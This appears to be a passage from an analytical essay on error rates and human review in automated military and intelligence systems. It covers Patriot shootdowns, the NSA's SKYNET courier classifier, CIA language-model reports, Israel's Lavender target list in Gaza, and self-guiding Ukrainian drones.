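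The self-defense rule that led to the Tornado's loss is the hardest part of the arrangement to justify. Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. Protecting batteries from anti-radiation missiles was a secondary task, and the British inquiry thought much tighter criteria for identifying those missiles would have matched the threat from Iraq. The Army could have adopted such criteria without changing Patriot's ballistic missile defense.

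A missed missile would fall on soldiers, possibly the battery crew, while a false alarm killed pilots from another service or country. This gave the Army a reason to accept more false alarms than the coalition as a whole should have wanted. After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says getting permission would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the new rule did no harm.

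### How far automation bias explains the shootdowns

Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory attributed the shootdowns partly to *automation bias*, which is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. The general who commissioned their inquiry asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. If the crew has too little training to question the computer, the system is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the official rules on human control.

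The Tornado case supports this diagnosis. The crew decided to fire based on a classification that they had neither the training nor the information to challenge. Human review in such a case adds no second source of evidence. The loss of the F/A-18 is a weaker example. If Hawley's account is correct, the tactical director forgot or did not know which mode the batteries were in, and never approved an engagement. The crews also had what looked like independent confirmation from several radars. The officers who spared the second F/A-18 showed that soldiers with the same training could doubt the computer if they had time to check.

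*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the faulty identification equipment left crews little time or information to overrule the computer. It places most of the blame on a development process that tested the system with its operators only when the design was nearly finished. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a more recent study from Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air defense system to illustrate how an organization's policies and procedures shape automation bias. Another of its case studies concludes that interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Because these are case studies rather than controlled experiments, they can't show how many of the errors better training or displays would prevent.

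### What became of the fixes

The Defense Science Board wanted working identification equipment, better links between air defense systems, and more control for operators. The British inquiry asked for more research into how the Tornado's identification equipment could fail. The senior Royal Air Force commander who reviewed its findings also called for a cockpit warning whenever that equipment failed and for a check of every aircraft's equipment after takeoff. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

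Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the clearest change to Patriot itself, a feature called Weapon Safe that requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby. The Army also tried out a larger command post because it believed two people in a van should no longer make these decisions alone. In 2017 the Air Force still held authority to approve any Patriot shot.

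Software and training improved less. In 2006 the Army tested a major upgrade meant to correct the faults of 2003, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent," Hawley reported. The request to release the upgrade mostly did not address these problems. The Pentagon's head of operational testing concluded from a later test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

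Crews now train on situations like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer, and that it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced something they had not practiced.

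## AI screening in intelligence agencies

SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), searched Pakistani phone records for people whose movements and phone use resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. A courier could be a valuable lead, since the CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking one. Unlike a Patriot battery, SKYNET produced only a list, so the harm from a mistake depended on how people used the list. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from two sets of slides that the whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published.

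### How SKYNET picked out phones

The June 2012 slides on courier detection that The Intercept released describe an experiment on about 55 million *selectors*, which are identifiers such as phone numbers. One person can have several. The NSA had linked seven selectors to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It looked for others with similar behavior across 80 features, including how much they traveled, and ignored whether they had ever been in contact with a known courier.

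The first version averaged the known couriers' behavior and measured how closely every other selector matched that average. To find half of the couriers, it had to flag at least 20% of everyone else. The NSA then tried a *random forest*, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. According to the slides, this method also found half of the couriers, but with a false alarm rate of 0.18%.

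To test the model, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers and checked how highly it scored the seventh, then repeated the test for each of the others. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

Seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Missing half means missing three or four, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 10% to 90%. The false alarm rate is just as unreliable, because at this setting it depends on one courier's score, the median of the seven. A rate of 0.18% means that about 180 of the 100,000 random selectors scored higher than that courier.

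Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, making the same complaint about the small number of known cases. Ball added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on its training records. The slides show that the NSA held each courier out of the training data, so that objection doesn't apply in its simple form. But couriers for the same leaders may have shared routes and habits, and a model that can identify one of them after training on the other six might not identify a courier from another network. The NSA had also already found these seven, and couriers who were better at hiding probably used their phones differently, so the real miss rate may have been higher than 50%.

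### What the false alarm rate means for 55 million phones

At a setting that misses half of the real couriers, a 0.18% false alarm rate across 55 million selectors produces about 99,000 false alarms. The NSA later added training examples by searching its own reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. That cut the rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 false alarms.

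Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knew. The table assumes that 1,000 of the selectors belonged to couriers.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Couriers found | Precision | Error-cost ratio at which acting on a flag breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 198 |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10% | 9 |

Whether 0.5% precision is good enough depends on what "acting" means. If it means spending an hour of an analyst's time, missing a courier who could lead to al-Qaeda's leaders might easily be 198 times as bad as wasting that hour. A ratio that high is hard to defend if acting means killing the phone's owner. TechRaptor's *NSA's Machine Learning Algorithm May Be Killing Innocent People* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who compared the stakes with advertising, where a mistake by Google shows someone an ad for the wrong car.

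At an hour per phone, checking 99,000 false alarms would occupy about 50 analysts for a year, while checking 4,400 would occupy two analysts for a little over a year. The NSA instead looked at the 500 highest-scoring selectors. Of these, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with less than one on average in a random sample of that size. The NSA took this as a sign that its approach was promising.

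That evidence is partly circular. Before the NSA added phones from its own reports to the training data, only 5 of the top 500 were already under surveillance, compared with 21 afterward. The added phones trained the model on what NSA analysts already found suspicious, and the NSA then counted agreement with its analysts as success. The slides don't show how many of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

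### Leads or targets

The highest-scoring selector that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's slide labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and traveled to meet militants as part of his job. The slide also showed his number on a terrorist watch list, so the government had apparently put him on the list before SKYNET scored him.

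Zaidan's travel and calls did resemble those of couriers, so the program had found the behavior it was searching for, but it had probably raised a false alarm about his membership in al-Qaeda. The watch list entry made that mistake harder to see because it agreed with the program's result.

In 2016, Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have mislabeled thousands of innocent people as terrorists and that some might have died as a result. Its article quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, as saying "we kill people based on metadata." Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* reports that Martin Robbins disputed this account in The Guardian.

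The slides support the view that the output was a set of leads, since they describe the results as preliminary. Killing a courier would also destroy the chance to follow him to his leaders. Flags did not lead automatically to strikes. Ars Technica puts the deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at between 2,500 and 4,000. Even if everyone killed had been a SKYNET false alarm, at least 95% of the 99,000 flags would have led to no strike.

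There was also time for human review. MTV Lebanon's *Guns Don't Kill People, Algorithms Do that Now*, a repost of a John Naughton column, cites a slide that gives the average wait for presidential approval of a drone target as 58 days. The second set of SKYNET slides from The Intercept lists the courier model as one tool among several and calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports. But the checks it describes are mostly further searches of phone data, for people who met or traveled with the suspect, and these can't easily correct a mistake that comes from the same data. For example, a journalist who travels to interview militants really does meet them, so a search for his contacts may not clear him. The analysts were then supposed to repeat the procedure on each new phone, so one false lead could produce more.

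This evidence doesn't rule out that SKYNET contributed to a strike. The NSA declined to answer detailed questions about how it used the results. The slides don't show whether the experiment became a regular operation, which cutoff analysts used, or how many flagged people were innocent.

### Language models at the CIA and the NSA

In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft their main judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for a person to review. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also promised that people would make the "key decisions," according to a Politico story reposted by Simple News Channel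 (2026). *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the NSA's head of cybersecurity said AI tools could speed up work that takes days or weeks.

These accounts include no error rates, and neither does *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), a June speech by the CIA's director about the agency's use of technology. The agencies may have measured these rates in secret, but from officials' public statements, outsiders know less about the error rates of the CIA's language models than about SKYNET's.

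The rules on human review have also become less clear. A US framework from October 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI unless they warned the reader. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the framework also required detailed safeguards before an agency could use AI to classify someone as a suspected terrorist, a requirement that would have covered a program like SKYNET.

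In June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11. According to ExecutiveGov, it rescinded the memorandum behind the 2024 framework "and associated guidance," which seems to include the rule on warnings. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says AI systems must be robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. But the memorandum did not directly settle how much human involvement AI tools require, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

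### Rivals as a reason to hurry

Officials openly cite competitors as a reason to adopt AI quickly. Ellis said that China had caught up technologically over the past five to ten years and that the CIA had to keep its edge. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House increasingly believed US agencies were adopting AI too slowly while China and others tried to build their own versions. Ratcliffe said in June that the CIA could not "wait for a risk-free approach" because none existed, and that it would take "smart risks" and correct its course as it went. The CIA was already concerned about Soviet work on artificial intelligence in 1964, according to Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026).

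Part of Ratcliffe's case is strong. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, and the security assessment that followed took at least nine more. By then the product was out of date. Such delays can leave an agency with an older, less accurate model than it could have had.

A rival's progress is a weaker argument for relying on AI output without checking it. If China's analysts work faster, speed becomes more valuable to the CIA, but the CIA's models don't become more accurate. Ratcliffe's example of urgency also supports checking more carefully. He said American forces had only minutes to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, so the intelligence "had to be crystal clear." That deadline applied to the raid, and the agency could prepare and check its information beforehand.

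Course correction, the other half of Ratcliffe's approach, requires the agency to find out when it has made a mistake.

### When nobody sees the error

An intelligence report about another government's intentions may never be proved right or wrong, whereas a weapon's mistakes often leave evidence, such as the wreckage of the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down. The people who rely on the report usually can't check it themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, the pseudonymous counterintelligence analyst Martin describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate their senses, because they can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings.

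According to The Intercept, a contractor named Dennis Montgomery convinced the CIA that he could decode al-Qaeda messages hidden in Al Jazeera's broadcasts. This false intelligence reportedly led President George W. Bush to ground several transatlantic flights in December 2003. No attack on those flights followed, but the same would have happened if the warning had been real and the grounding had stopped the plot. A decision-maker who acts on a false warning may therefore count it as a success.

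If analysts had tested Montgomery's method before anyone acted on it, the error would only have wasted some of their time. Whether a system produces leads or decisions depends on how people use its output, so the same software can change roles without any change to its code. The KGB's RYAN computer model would have gone from producing leads to producing decisions if Soviet leaders had made an attack conditional on its score.

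Language models make this shift easier because their output looks like a finished judgment. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. If two analysts repeat the same wrong hypothesis in separate reports, a reader may make the same mistake as the Patriot crews and treat the repetition as independent confirmation.

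Checking can also use up the time the tool was supposed to save. An analyst can investigate one suspicious phone far more easily than search 55 million, but checking a summary properly means reading the original. Suppose a model summarizes 10,000 intercepted messages a day and gets 1% of them seriously wrong. Comparing one summary in ten with its source would miss about 90 of the 100 errors, while comparing all of them would save almost no time. Links from each claim to the passage behind it would make checking faster, but they would not reveal what the model had left out.

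Misses are a particular problem when AI decides what analysts read. As long as the NSA kept its other methods, a courier SKYNET missed was no safer than before. But when a triage tool replaces the analysts' own reading, nobody may look at the messages it ranks low. An agency could estimate the miss rate by having people read a random sample of those messages.

AI could also make some errors easier to trace. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished reports usually omit the hypotheses an analyst rejected and the doubts about sources. It proposes using AI to record each step in a log that others can search and audit. Another article in the CIA's journal, *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), proposes that collection, analysis and distribution happen at the same time. A wrong judgment could then reach a policymaker before any analyst has checked it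 against the evidence, unless the agency builds in a pause for review.

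## The Lavender target list in Gaza, 2023–2024

Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence tool for finding militants in Gaza, began as an aid to analysts. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that about two weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began treating Lavender's output as a list of people to bomb. The IDF denies this.

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, published the report in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. He had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to find targets during the war. +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the two outlets' reports are not independent evidence. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, outsiders can't fully check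 the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

### What the officers described

Lavender reportedly gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the method in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Like SKYNET, the software rates people by their resemblance to a few confirmed cases. Everyone who scores above the army's cutoff becomes a potential target.

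In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had built a case against each one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it needed another way to find them.

Before the army relied on Lavender, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Officers could then adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

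A tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. The air force then bombed the house, using unguided bombs for junior militants to save more expensive ones. Two officers said the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. According to B., the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. For a senior commander, it sometimes exceeded 100. An American general who had helped run the campaign against ISIS said in 2021 that its limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Abraham said in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20.

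The officers gave different accounts of how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions. But others said the army approved the list only about two weeks into the war, and one said the army added everyone on the list to the tracking programs a few weeks later. If the first officer is right, Lavender led to far fewer strikes than the size of its list suggests.

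### The Israeli military's account

In a June 2024 statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence. According to the IDF, a person's presence in the database can't be the sole basis for an attack. An analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike rather than apply a fixed allowance to a whole category of targets.

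The IDF also told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. A rule can require an independent examination without ensuring that it takes longer than 20 seconds. The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI center described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The center's head said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the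 final decisions.

### What a 10% error rate means

In a list of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate means 3,700 mistakes. A sample of several hundred names gives only an estimate of that rate. If staff checked 300 names and found 10% wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The 90% figure is Lavender's precision. With 3,700 people wrongly flagged out of 2.3 million residents, its false alarm rate would have been about 0.16%. SKYNET had a similar false alarm rate in an early test, but its precision was probably far lower because al-Qaeda's couriers were much rarer among Pakistani phone users than Hamas fighters were in Gaza.

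The 90% precision figure comes from a sample that left out several kinds of error. At that precision, a strike seems easy to justify, because the alarm rule favors one whenever missing a militant is more than one-ninth as bad as killing a man by mistake.

The accuracy check measured affiliation with Hamas, whereas the IDF's legal standard is membership of an armed group or direct participation in the fighting. Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defense. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative." If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct result.

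The result also applied only to the cutoff in use at the time. B. said that the army attacked at a lower cutoff on days without enough targets, and that at times Lavender began marking police officers and civil defense workers. For example, if a strict cutoff yields 20,000 names, 90% of them correct, and a lower one adds 17,000 names, 60% of them correct, the share of correct names on the whole list falls to 76% and the number of mistakes rises from 2,000 to 8,800. Assuming a 10% error rate would predict only 3,700 mistakes. People just above any cutoff are the least certain cases, so the average error rate for the whole list understates the chance that they are misidentified.

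Other errors arose after Lavender had marked someone. B. said its most common mistake was to lead to the wrong man because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A check of names on one date can't measure how many phones will later change hands. If 10% changed hands before the strike, and the sample had not counted them, the chance of finding the right man would drop from 90% to 81%. Confirming that the person on the phone was male would not catch this error. Sometimes the target had also left home before the bomb fell.

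### Harm to people who were never on the list

Even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected a target's family or neighbors. The table assumes that every strike kills the marked man.

| Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian share of all deaths if 90% of targets are correct | Civilian share if all targets are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 67% |
| 5 | 85% | 83% |
| 15 | 94% | 94% |

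Once a typical strike kills several bystanders, better identification of targets makes little difference to the civilian share of the dead. +972 Magazine has reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database whose figures imply that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That share is close to the table's figures for five bystanders, but it covers the whole war, including ground fighting, so it can't be used to confirm how many people Lavender strikes killed.

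The army's estimates of bystanders also contained errors. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, the army reportedly divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If half of a sector's residents had left, the army would count a building that normally housed ten people as holding five.

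An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a single building. If 20 of the 40 residents of four such buildings remained and all sheltered in one, the method would put five people in each. A strike on the building holding all 20 would then appear to be well within a limit of 15. Power cuts and dead phones could also leave people out of the estimate entirely. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

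The army rarely counted the civilians a strike had killed, according to Just Security, so officers could not learn how far off their estimates were. The sample check showed how often Lavender misidentified people as targets, but there was no equivalent error rate for the estimates of civilian deaths.

### Which part of the timing rule could justify haste

Hamas was not close to deploying a similar system, so the adversarial pressure in the timing rule, hL, was close to zero. Under that rule, only b, the benefit lost by waiting, could justify using Lavender's list before officers had checked it properly.

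Israel had a serious case for acting quickly. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. Israeli troops were preparing to enter Gaza and would face fewer militants if the air force killed some first. Targets also became harder to find at home once most of the population had fled.

This argument is strongest for Hamas's most dangerous fighters, but the army did not need Lavender's whole list to pursue them. In the first two weeks it put several thousand people into its tracking programs, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank teams and anyone known to have entered Israel on 7 October. The rest of the list was mostly junior members, whom one officer called "garbage targets." If the army did not consider a man worth a guided bomb, it could probably have waited a day or two to check who he was.

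Some of the pressure was simply to produce more targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical analysis, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an account from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" When told that the army did not have that many approved, he said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. B. said superiors shouted at his team to produce more targets.

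The number of targets attacked measures an air force's activity rather than how much weaker the enemy has become. If officials treat that number as the benefit, lowering Lavender's threshold will always look useful, even when the additional names belong to police officers.

Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The army attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. But Netanyahu's reported remark suggests that political leaders might have demanded heavy bombing even without approved targets. In that case, some of the deaths would have happened without Lavender.

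### Whether more human review was possible

An officer who defended the use of Lavender said there was no time in war to build a case against every target, and that junior militants were not worth the staff time. Spending an hour checking each of the 37,000 names would have taken 100 officers on 12-hour shifts about a month.

But the army had to check only the people it was about to bomb. It struck an average of about 430 targets of all kinds a day in those 35 days. Spending an extra hour on each would have taken about 36 officers working 12-hour shifts. An hour might not have been enough to establish that a man was a militant, and trained analysts were presumably scarce. Even so, the army had options between reviewing the whole list and giving each name 20 seconds.

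B. also defended Lavender by saying that everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point about human target selection, since a grieving officer might misjudge evidence too. But it supports using Lavender to propose names more than it supports removing the check on them. Keeping Lavender as an auxiliary tool, as it had been before the war, would have retained most of the benefit.

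### Costs borne by people outside the decision

When Lavender wrongly marked a man, the immediate harm fell on him and everyone in his house, none of whom had any part in choosing the cutoff.

The alarm rule in its basic form has no place for the harm that even a correct alarm can do. To include it, let V be the harm prevented by killing an actual militant, measured so that one civilian death counts as 1. Let n be the expected number of bystanders killed and p the chance that the target is correct. A strike prevents more harm than it does only if

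pV > n + (1 − p)

With p at 90% and 15 bystanders, V must be above 16.8, so leaving one junior militant alive would have to be about as bad as the deaths of 17 civilians. Perfect identification would lower the threshold only to 15. If the decision-makers gave each civilian death a tenth of its full weight, V would need to exceed just 1.7, and many more strikes would seem justified.

The law does not compare military advantage with civilian harm in units of lives, so this is not a legal test. But the officers' accounts suggest that the army gave little weight to bystanders' lives. It was unwilling to use a guided bomb on a junior militant but accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill him.

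After the Patriot shootdowns, the victims' own governments investigated, and the US Air Force restricted the batteries. Families in Gaza had no such power to restrict the Israeli army. B. thought the strikes would eventually harm Israel too, because bereaved families would give Hamas recruits for years. A commander under pressure to produce targets that day had little reason to consider this.

Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 the month before. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of these people died because Lavender had marked someone.

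### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is not civilian. Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty. Both accept a duty to take feasible precautions, though Just Security notes that they define it more narrowly. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the treaty's version binding on them as customary law.

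The duty to verify targets does not specify a maximum error rate. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the reported account of Lavender as an example without assuming that it is true. He argues that measuring the rate of false alarms is itself a precaution, because commanders can't otherwise judge what further checks would achieve. If the rate is extremely high and human reviewers don't correct it, attacks based on the system may be indiscriminate, which the law forbids. At lower rates, the army must reduce errors further when the humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage, such as slower operations or more militants missed. An army might therefore have to halve a rate of 20% but not a rate of 1%.

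Wolf's test resembles the alarm rule, but an army that applies it must include civilians in the calculation. If 10% of targets are wrong, an extra check that catches half of the errors would spare 50 misidentified men in 1,000 strikes. If each strike also killed five bystanders, the check would spare another 250 people. Saving the time of a few dozen officers would be a weak reason to skip it.

Lawyers disagree about how much doubt the law allows. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains that under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, a commander may attack despite some doubt after acting in good faith on the available information and taking feasible steps to verify the target. On that reading, a 90% probability might be enough for an individual strike if no better check was feasible. By contrast, Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock concluded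 in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. If the IDF's account is right, however, 10% was only the error rate of a tool that supplied leads, and the analysts' later checks would have determined how many civilians the army attacked by mistake.

Time pressure is another point of dispute. Just Security expects the IDF to argue that better information was not feasible early in the war, and that Hamas's use of human shields made precautions harder. It accepts that this may be true of many strikes but rejects it as a general excuse, because Israeli drones could observe any building in Gaza within minutes. It also cites Israel's Supreme Court, which required the most thoroughly verified information for targeted killings. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens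 the time for verification can't use lack of time as an excuse.

A known error rate also makes it harder to assign blame. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask whether responsibility for an AI-assisted mistake lies with programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors. Ben Daniel points out that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time. An officer who approved one name from Lavender's list could believe it was probably correct, while whoever approved using the whole list could expect thousands of names to be wrong.

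## Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

Most of the AI on drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine keeps a drone flying toward a target its pilot has already chosen, which is a narrower task than Lavender's task of proposing people to attack. The drones are mostly first-person-view (FPV) models, small quadcopters that carry explosives and send live video to the pilot. In 2022 Ukraine could make about 5,000 drones of all kinds a year. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* projects a capacity of 7 million for 2026.

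### Why pilots lose their drones

Most attacks with first-person-view (FPV) drones fail. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian operators as saying that missions with these small, cheap drones usually succeed 10% to 15% of the time. Highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%.

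Jamming is a major reason pilots lose control of their drones. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting strong signals on the same frequencies. Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 meters, so a pilot may lose control in the last stretch of flight, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 33 to 50 meters in that time.

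The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a small camera and computer that take over at this point. The pilot finds a truck on the video and flips a switch. The software draws a red square around the truck and starts flying the drone. One algorithm follows the truck as it moves, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps updating the truck's outline. According to CSIS, such software can lock on in combat from about 1 kilometer away on average. By the time the drone comes within range of a 300-meter jammer, it no longer needs its link to the pilot.

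*Automatic target recognition* is a separate function in which software searches the video for objects and labels them as tanks, trucks or people. Either the pilot or the drone's own program then picks one to attack. A recognition error can send the drone accurately into the wrong object, whereas a failed lock usually makes it miss.

### How often guided drones hit

CSIS estimates that letting a drone steer itself in the final approach raises its success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The study draws on interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a financial interest in high success rates. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which the same pilots flew both kinds of drone against similar targets. A hit means only that the drone lands within a "reasonable" distance, so it will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armor is thin.

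Guidance also lets pilots attack targets they could not otherwise reach. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, one pilot said he had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometers away, and that the strike would have been impossible without guidance.

The weaknesses are well known, though there are no public figures for most of them. The cameras work less well in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Both armies set out inflatable tanks and other decoys, and the software can lose camouflaged or fast-moving targets. One manufacturer's system can supposedly follow a vehicle at 80 kilometers an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Small computers also limit the software. The best object-detection models that fit on them perform roughly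 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### What a hit costs

CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100 in 2025, and Steckler put it at $300 in 2026. The table uses an assumed cost of $200 for adding guidance to a $500 drone.

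| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Drones needed per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, ordinary pilot | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| Unguided, very skilled pilot | $500 | 50% | 2 | $1,000 |
| Guided | $700 | 70% | 1.4 | $1,000 |
| Guided, in thick fog | $700 | 20% | 5 | $3,500 |

For an ordinary pilot, the guided drone is the cheaper choice as long as it hits more than 21% of the time. Choosing it would still be right if the true hit rate were only a third of the reported 70%. Few of the choices in earlier sections would still be right if the failure rate had been misjudged by that much.

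By these figures, the self-guiding features save no money for a very skilled pilot, but such pilots are scarce. Soldiers told Steckler's sources that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, whereas CSIS found that people can learn to use the self-guiding features in 30 minutes to a day. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so the shorter training may matter as much as the price.

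### Why early fielding is easy to defend here

When a guided drone fails at the front, its owner typically loses $700 and misses an opportunity. Unguided drones fail more often, in much the same way.

Suppose a unit needs 1,000 hits a year. It would spend about $3.3 million with ordinary drones and about $1 million with guided ones. If it kept using ordinary drones for a year while waiting for a version with an 80% hit rate, it would spend an extra $2.3 million to save $125 per hit afterward. It could instead buy the 70% version now and install the better software later. Buying now rules out almost no later choices, so the option value of waiting is close to zero.

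The drones also fail often enough for units to learn from the failures. After 100 flights, a unit can estimate a hit rate of 70% to within about 9 percentage points, and Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. By contrast, the Soviet Union never faced the kind of attack its satellites were meant to detect, and Patriot batteries fired on only 11 targets in the 2003 war.

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler reports that the process can now take as little as two weeks. Asked about the risk of a new system failing at the front, one soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Developers then retrain their models on recent footage, which helps the models keep up with new decoys and camouflage.

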